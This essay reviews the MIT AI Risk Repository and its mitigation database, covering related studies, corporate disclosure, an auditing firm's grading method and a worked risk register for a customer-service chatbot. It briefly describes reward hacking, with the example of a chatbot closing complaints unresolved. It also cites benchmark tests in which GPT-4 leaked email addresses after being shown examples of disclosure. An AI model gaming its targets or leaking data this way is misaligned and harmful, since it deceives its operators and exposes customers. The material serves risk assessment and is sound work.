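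The database's most important limitation, which the team itself states, is that it shows what the literature proposes, not what organisations use or how well the mitigations work. The team defines a mitigation as something that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but an action could enter the database without evidence that it does this. "Proposed mitigation" would be a more accurate name for each of the 2,206 items. The MIT AI Risk Initiative instructs AI assistants that answer questions from its website to separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness.

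### From a fraud entry to candidate actions

The entry invented earlier ("A criminal clones a voice to ask a relative for money") belongs to the fraud subdomain, which also includes plagiarism by students, blackmail and humiliating sexual images. A bank's checks on payments may help against the voice-cloning fraud, but they do nothing about plagiarism. Someone looking for mitigations should therefore start from the entry and use the subdomain only to narrow the search.

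The next step is to divide the fraud into stages. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of AI agents, uses a bow-tie diagram for this. The unwanted event, here the relative sending the money, goes in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Controls on the causes make the event less likely, and controls on the consequences limit the damage.

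The table below is an illustrative match to the 23 subcategories of 2025, using their published definitions.

| Stage | Candidate action | Subcategory | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal opens an account | Verify who uses the cloning tool | Access management | Definition mentions deliberate misuse |
| The criminal uploads a recording | Refuse to clone a voice without the speaker's consent | Model safety engineering | Coder's judgement |
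| The criminal makes many clones | Look for suspicious patterns of use | Post-deployment monitoring | Definition mentions misuse |
| The relative hears the voice | Detect or label synthetic speech | Content safety controls | Definition mentions misuse |
| The relative believes it | Teach families to call back on a known number | No clear match | – |
| The relative sends money | Delay unusual bank payments | No clear match | – |
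| The provider learns of the fraud | Suspend the account | Incident response and recovery | Definition mentions misuse |
| Other companies face the same gang | Share details of the attack | Incident reporting | Coder's judgement |
| The victim wants the money back | Offer a complaint and compensation process | User rights and recourse | Coder's judgement |

Even the stronger links depend only on the word "misuse". None of the definitions mentions fraud, and a coder who wanted a narrower match could reject several of the links. The last link is probably the weakest, because the victim of a cloned voice may never have used the AI system.

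The fraud is a post-deployment risk, but a developer would have to build the consent check before releasing the tool. Filtering for post-deployment mitigations would therefore remove one of the most promising actions. Users shouldn't match a risk's timing code to a mitigation's lifecycle code, because the first records when the risk occurs and the second records when the mitigation is carried out.

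The two actions without a clear match take place outside the AI system and could work even if the criminal used a model with no safeguards. The 2026 database may include more actions of this kind, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its contents as ranging from changes in how people build AI to helping society adapt. But its rules would exclude a guide for banks on voice-cloning scams, because such a guide covers only one sector and one risk. Someone researching fraud should therefore search that specialist literature as well.

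Incident records show that the risk is real, but the table contains no evidence that any of the nine actions reduces it. Each action would need its own test. A bank could delay unusual payments for a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' losses. A voice-cloning company could measure how many fraudulent requests it refuses, but it would also need to know how many of the criminals it turned away went to a competitor.

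### What people did after real incidents

A researcher can also start with incidents and record how people responded. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,705 news articles from three incident collections. They prompted a language model to extract the actions described in each article and found explicit actions in 6,893 articles. They sorted these actions using MIT's 2025 taxonomy and added categories for those that didn't fit.

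The researchers kept the 23 original subcategories and added nine. Two of these, on investigating incidents and on training and support, extend existing categories. The other seven belong to four new categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as limits on a system or feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

The researchers assigned 23,994 labels, about 3.5 per article, which is further evidence that a single problem usually draws several responses. Of these labels, 9,629, or 40%, fell in the new subcategories. The paper describes this as a 67% increase in coverage because it compares the labels in the new subcategories with the remaining labels, not with the total.

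Popchanovska and colleagues criticise the original taxonomy for relying entirely on published literature and argue that real practice is a better basis. The 40% figure partly supports them. The 13 source documents are mostly advice to organisations on developing and running AI responsibly, so it's unsurprising that lawsuits and penalties don't fit the taxonomy well. A company using the 2025 list to prepare for a scandal would have found advice on incident response but no category for enforcement action against the company.

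The incident data have the opposite bias. When testing or alignment prevents a harm, there is usually no incident and no article, so the collection contains almost no record of successful prevention. Journalists can also see a lawsuit or a ban more easily than a change to a company's training data. The articles therefore can't show that legal action deserves 40% of mitigation effort. The unit of analysis is the article, so a famous incident with 50 articles could also contribute 50 times as many labels as an obscure one with a single article.

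"Avoidance and denial" also doesn't meet MIT's definition of a mitigation, because denying responsibility for an incident doesn't make the harm less likely or less serious. The extended taxonomy is better described as a list of responses to incidents. Despite the paper's title, the taxonomy's labels record what people did without showing whether it worked.

Each kind of list can help find actions that the other misses. The 2026 database still draws on published frameworks, so the criticism applies to it too, although its instrument axis might cover some of the missing responses. Sorting the same 6,893 articles with the new taxonomy would show how many still don't fit.

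### What large companies disclose

News reports cover companies mostly when something goes wrong. For evidence of ordinary practice, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines 539 public documents collected in early 2026 from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample consists of the 100 largest and a random 100 of the next 900.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one AI risk mitigation. The team estimates that 38.6% of the largest 1,000 did so (95% interval: 30.7% to 46.5%). Of the top 100, 68 acknowledged at least one of the Repository's 24 risks, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any of these risks.

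The team had planned to match each mitigation to a risk, but companies almost never gave enough detail. For example, 29 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged fraud as a risk, including 49% of those in sectors that the Delphi panel considered extremely vulnerable to it. The study can't show how many of these companies do anything specific about fraud.

Two people who independently coded the same sample of 500 passages agreed fairly well on whether a passage reported any mitigation (kappa 0.56 to 0.84), but much less on which mitigation it was (kappa 0.24 to 0.42). A language model did about as badly at identifying the mitigation. Saeri and colleagues blame vague company statements and an unreleased draft taxonomy whose categories were hard to distinguish, which they have since revised heavily. The 2026 database should be easier to code, because frameworks usually describe an action more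 fully than an annual report does. Still, the low agreement is a reason to distrust small differences between types of mitigation, including those in the incident study, until someone has measured how well coders agree on those types.

The 71 companies may do much more or much less than they publish. The team emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied. Companies were sampled by stock-market value, so the sample includes developers such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba but leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly listed. Some companies in the sample help fund the MIT groups behind the study, though the authors state that these companies had no influence on it.

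*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026), a larger British study, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about it. The number of companies that mention a risk or a mitigation could therefore rise quickly while their practices hardly change.

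Better reporting rules would help match risks to mitigations. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, already requires organisations to list every control and justify including or excluding it. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, replaced its open questions with structured ones in May 2026. According to Saeri and colleagues, the questions still don't cover which mitigation addresses which risk. PRIMER could fill this gap only if companies use it and name the risk each action addresses.

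### Evidence that a mitigation works

Knowing that an organisation uses a mitigation is not enough to recommend it. In his slides for NIST, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson lists finding the best mitigations for specific risks as a gap and proposes asking experts about feasibility and cost. The Delphi panel's estimates cover unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" as a group, so they can't help anyone choose among 2,206 mitigations.

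Some mitigations remove part of what makes a system useful. Developers in *The Perils of Agency* often had to restrict an agent's autonomy, tools or ability to adapt to make it safer. They also lacked established, reliable controls for agents and mature ways to assess the risks. A company that finds ten proposed controls in a database could likewise have no good way to choose between them.

Adding a column for each mitigation's stage of development would make the databases more informative. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, classifies countermeasures using MIT's 23 subcategories and records whether researchers have only proposed each one, designed or built it, or evaluated it. The same column in the MIT database would let a bank or a regulator set aside untested ideas. The database would also need a column for results, since an evaluation can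 find that a measure makes no difference.

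## Using a synthesis and judging whether it helps

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot to run its customer service. The chatbot uses another company's language model, answers questions about bills and can refund up to £50 without human approval. Slattery and colleagues recommend the Repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, so the supplier's team reviews the chatbot against them before launch.

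### From 24 subdomains to a risk register

Nine subdomains seem not to apply, including AI welfare, competition between developers, and disinformation campaigns. The team keeps the other 15.

The team should read every risk's definition before removing any, because names alone are a poor guide to relevance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" includes reward hacking, in which a system meets its target in a way nobody wanted. This can apply even to a billing chatbot, since one trained to close complaints quickly might close them without solving them. "Governance failure" mainly concerns regulation that fails to keep up with the technology, rather than a company with nobody in charge of AI. The team should also write down a reason for each removal so that a colleague can challenge it.

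The team would then read the entries. The 24 subdomains hold 1,506 entries, an average of about 63, so 15 subdomains would have roughly 940. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about eight hours, much of it on repeats, but that is still far quicker than finding and reading 74 documents. The team could start with the entries from Stanley and Lettie's chatbot taxonomy, which draws on real incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, their report also links its risks to mitigations and includes a protocol for implementing them.

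The team then has to add what the Repository lacks. Because the search excluded lists for a single sector, the supplier will find little about its duties to customers who depend on electric medical equipment. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, sorts risks into nine categories. Three of these have no MIT subdomain of their own: financial risks, legal compliance, and contestability and redress, meaning whether people can challenge a decision. The toolkit also has a workbook for recording each risk with its score, treatment and owner. Part of the supplier's register might look like this:

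| Subdomain | Risk for this chatbot | Owner | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | It quotes a tariff that doesn't exist | Head of billing | Ask 500 past customer questions and check the answers against the tariff list |
| Loss of privacy | It shows one customer's bill to another | Data protection officer | Try to extract details of dummy accounts, both directly and after showing it an example of a leak |
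| Unequal performance | It solves fewer problems for people who write poor English | Customer service manager | Submit 200 complaints in two versions and compare the results |
| Fraud | A criminal talks it into a refund | Fraud team | Have staff attempt refunds with stolen details |
| AI pursuing its own goals | It closes complaints without solving them | Product manager | In a pilot, phone a random sample of customers whose complaints it closed |
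| None | A customer can't reach a person to dispute a decision | Complaints manager | Have staff pose as customers and time them |

The Repository supplies the first column and plenty of ideas for the second. The team has to work out the rest, including what result would be bad enough to delay the launch.

The supplier also has to score the risks, because the Repository does not weight them. The toolkit rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Wrong tariff quotes with a likelihood above 80% and a fairly low impact would score 5 × 2 = 10. A leak of the whole customer database with a likelihood below 5% would score 1 × 5 = 5, whether its probability was 4% or 0.01%. The supplier should therefore look separately at every risk with the highest impact score.

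Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. I'd be careful about relying on this documentation as a legal defence, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative itself tells AI assistants not to present its datasets as legal or safety advice. A full register is evidence that someone considered each risk, but only test results show how the chatbot behaves.

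### Who uses the Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and more than 360 citations across its work. These figures show interest, but someone can cite a database without using it. The appendix to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting on openness and AI safety, praises the Repository but then lists seven domains that aren't the Repository's, including "economic impact" and "societal well-being" but none for malicious use.

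Sorting citations by purpose would separate reuse from mere mention. Golpayegani and colleagues did this for their own ontologies, AIRO and VAIR. Citing works mentioned them as related work 59 times and evaluated them only twice. The reuse rate was 35% for AIRO and 14% for VAIR. At those rates, about 50 to 125 of the Repository's 360 citations would be cases of reuse, although its citations could follow a different pattern.

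Researchers provide the clearest examples of use. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* applies the Repository's 24 subdomains directly to a company's safety policy. The paper cites the Repository's recency, thoroughness and "apparent credibility" as reasons for choosing it. Apparent credibility can reinforce itself, because each new use makes the Repository look more credible to the next researcher.

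The best-documented case of a company using a synthesis is Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says in a testimonial on the Initiative's website that the Repository gave the company a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. The resulting framework connects more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. However, the two projects aren't independent. Eisenberg gave feedback on the Repository, and *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* quotes an earlier framework of his in which one risk has exactly the same wording as an MIT subdomain. The MIT team used that framework as a source for its mitigation taxonomy, which Credo AI then used to organise its newer controls. Agreement between the MIT and Credo AI lists is therefore weak evidence that either is complete.

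There is less evidence of use by regulators and standards bodies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and NIST hosts slides by the Initiative. A talk can influence an official, but it doesn't show that an agency has adopted anything. The auditing company Eticas has mapped its own taxonomy to the Repository, but it places the Repository in a tier for research and vocabulary, below the laws and standards it uses to justify an audit.

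None of these examples shows that an AI system became safer. Saeri and colleagues offer a hopeful comparison with climate reporting. After the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But those companies had a legal duty to report, and emissions have a common unit. A voluntary list of risks with no agreed measurements might have a much smaller effect, or none.

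### Does each synthesis add one more taxonomy?

Critics of attempts to unify the lists reasonably complain that every attempt adds another. The MIT team, which set out to organize the many existing frameworks, has produced at least five classifications of its own: two of risks, two of mitigations and one of harms.

New lists have kept appearing. The Repository includes 21 documents from 2024 and 11 from 2025, together 43% of the collection. The team last ran a full search in April 2024 and has relied on recommendations since, so the lower figure for 2025 doesn't show a slowdown. Other lists have appeared outside the collection, including three 2025 frameworks for AI agents alone, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe, and the UK toolkit of September 2026, which has nine categories.

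A better test of the complaint would be to count how many new frameworks reuse existing categories, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The available examples are mixed. Popchanovska and colleagues extended MIT's mitigation taxonomy instead of starting a new one, partly in response to MIT's call for a systematic mapping between risks and mitigations. Eticas wrote its own categories and linked them to older ones. Most of these examples come from people who cite MIT's work, so they can't show how common reuse is across the field. Someone could estimate that by coding whether each of the 32 documents from 2024 and 2025 borrowed, extended or ignored an earlier list.

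Adding a shared taxonomy can reduce the total work of linking frameworks. Linking 74 frameworks directly to one another would take 74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 comparisons, while linking each of them to one shared taxonomy takes 74. This reduction depends on people using the taxonomy as a common reference rather than treating it as another competing framework.

### Eticas and the step from a name to a measurement

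Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas complain instead that almost all taxonomies stop once they have named the risks. They call the Repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", while accepting that a meta-review has to be broad. This is fair as a description, since the electricity supplier had to invent every test in its register.

Version 3 of the Eticas taxonomy, which the company described in July 2026, has ten categories and 70 subcategories. Eticas splits a risk that needs two different test methods and merges two risks that auditors would always test together. An audit typically covers ten to thirty subcategories.

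For each risk, the company lists the *mechanisms* by which it can occur. Personal data can leak, for example, because a model memorised it in training or because someone entered it earlier in a conversation. An auditor then chooses tests for a mechanism, measures how often the model fails, converts each failure rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and converts the severities into a grade from A to E. The worked example grades the GPT-4 results on leaked email addresses from the discussion of benchmarks:

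| Test | Addresses disclosed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 1 |
| Request after one example of a disclosure | 51% | 4 |
| Request after three examples | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity sets the grade, which is E. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because two of the three results have a severity of at least 3. It rightly avoids averages, since the mean of 45% would hide that the model completely resisted the easiest attack. But the grade hides this too, because a model that disclosed 84% of addresses in all three tests would presumably get the same grade and label. A buyer therefore needs to see the separate results.

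The thresholds also involve judgement. Disclosing data from the conversation reaches the top severity at 60%, but disclosing memorised data reaches it at 30%, because people whose data was in the training set may not know they are exposed. The lower threshold is sensible, though another auditor could defend 20% or 40%. Eticas describes its bands as a first attempt.

The example shows that an auditor can get from a named risk to a grade by steps that others can follow. It doesn't show that two auditors would choose the same tests, or that systems with good grades do less harm. The numbers come from a public benchmark, DecodingTrust, not an audit of a working product. Eticas has run the full process on selected risks in only two categories, privacy and bias. It sells audits and keeps most of its thresholds private, so outsiders can't yet check whether the method works as well for the other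 risks.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk links the categories of existing taxonomies without replacing them. Each link has a label such as exact, close, broader or narrower. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools built around the company's *AI Risk Atlas*, stores risks and their relations as a network. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, Nexus now includes the Eticas taxonomy as an external resource. Golpayegani and colleagues report that IBM also reused their AIRO ontology in it.

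The Eticas crosswalk covers 18 frameworks, and its links to the Repository vary in quality. The link for environmental harm works well because both taxonomies define it by energy use, carbon emissions and the materials in hardware. A company that measures its chatbot's electricity use can therefore file the result under either heading without losing anything.

Eticas calls its risk of leaking personal data an exact match for MIT's privacy subdomain. The correct label for the MIT subdomain would be "broader", because its definition also covers AI systems that correctly infer private facts. If the supplier's chatbot correctly guesses from a customer's electricity use that she works nights and lives alone, it has leaked no stored record and could pass every leakage test, but the guess still belongs in the MIT subdomain. Someone who trusted the "exact" label would think the tests covered such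 guesses.

A crosswalk can also miss links. The Eticas crosswalk links its category for AI agents to nothing in the Repository, although both taxonomies cover conflict and cascading failures among interacting agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the shortage of links to argue that older frameworks neglect agents. They may well be right about laws and standards, but the Repository shouldn't count as an example.

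Crosswalks also need updating as frameworks change. Eticas has since widened its leakage risk to include confidential business data, so a link that was exact for personal data may no longer be exact. Updating is harder with the Repository because its taxonomy exists only as spreadsheets, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out. The article and the website also number two subdomains differently, so a crosswalk that stored only "4.2" could send someone looking for fraud tests to weapons tests.

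The MIT AI Risk Navigator instead uses one taxonomy to connect different kinds of data. The supplier could open the page on false information and find risk entries, incidents and governance documents together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes this as "co-location rather than synthesis", because readers have to work out the connections themselves. Each incident is filed under only one domain, so readers also have to search more than one page. A chatbot's wrong answer about a gas leak could be filed under false information, overreliance or lack of robustness. The governance documents are mostly American, so a British supplier would learn little about its own obligations. In April 2026 the Navigator's developer was still exploring a systematic link from risks to mitigations, which is probably what the supplier would want most.

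### Whether the benefits outweigh the costs

The best argument for using a synthesis is that it reminds people of risks they would otherwise overlook. The average framework in the Repository covers eight of 24 subdomains, and a team working from memory may cover no more. The supplier might never have thought of reward hacking without the list.

Shared categories also make comparisons possible. Using the 24 subdomains, Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misaligned AI. They also found that the companies experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. These findings cover disclosure rather than safety, but nobody could have produced them using 200 companies' own terms for risks.

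However, a list of 24 headings can lead a team to stop looking for risks when it reaches the end. The supplier's most serious risk might be one that only an electricity company has, and it could be missing from a table with every row filled in. The size of the database could make this worse, because 1,725 entries look exhaustive. The supplier also has to keep its list current. If it had copied the subdomains in 2024, it would have missed the one on interacting agents, which matters more now that customers can send their own AI agents to dispute a bill.

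On balance, the Repository seems well worth using as a second step. A team can first write its own list, with people from billing, security and the complaints desk, then compare it with the 24 subdomains. This gives the team most of the protection against forgetting risks and makes it less likely to limit its thinking to the headings. That judgement is based on how the lists work, and an experiment could test it.

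### An experiment with and without the Repository

Researchers could plant 20 faults in a customer-service chatbot, such as a way to obtain another customer's address, then give many teams one day to assess it. People who know customer service but haven't seen the MIT taxonomy should choose the faults, since choosing them from its 24 subdomains would favour teams that had the list. Several faults should fall outside the taxonomy.

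The researchers would assign teams at random to three groups. One would get the Repository, another would get no list, and the third would get a general-purpose AI model and permission to ask it for risks. The last comparison is important because many companies would do exactly that, and if it works as well, the Repository's practical value to them is small. (The model may have learned from the Repository, so the result wouldn't settle whether the research behind it was worthwhile.)

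The main measure would be the number of planted faults each team found. The number of teams needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

If teams' scores had a standard deviation of three faults, detecting a difference of two faults would require 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 ≈ 36 teams per group, or 108 in all. A study of that size would be expensive but feasible, especially if the first attempt used students or trainee auditors.

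The researchers should count faults inside the taxonomy separately from those outside it. If teams with the Repository found more faults inside the taxonomy and fewer outside it, the list would be both helping them remember the faults it covers and narrowing their attention. Recording false alarms and hours worked would show whether any improvement came with more of either.

Teams may find faults without fixing them, so a second study would have to follow real companies. Researchers could offer training in the Repository to a random half of them and compare the two halves a year later. Outside testers posing as customers would give a fairer comparison than the companies' own incident logs, because a team that has learned to look for problems will probably record more of them even if its chatbot has improved.
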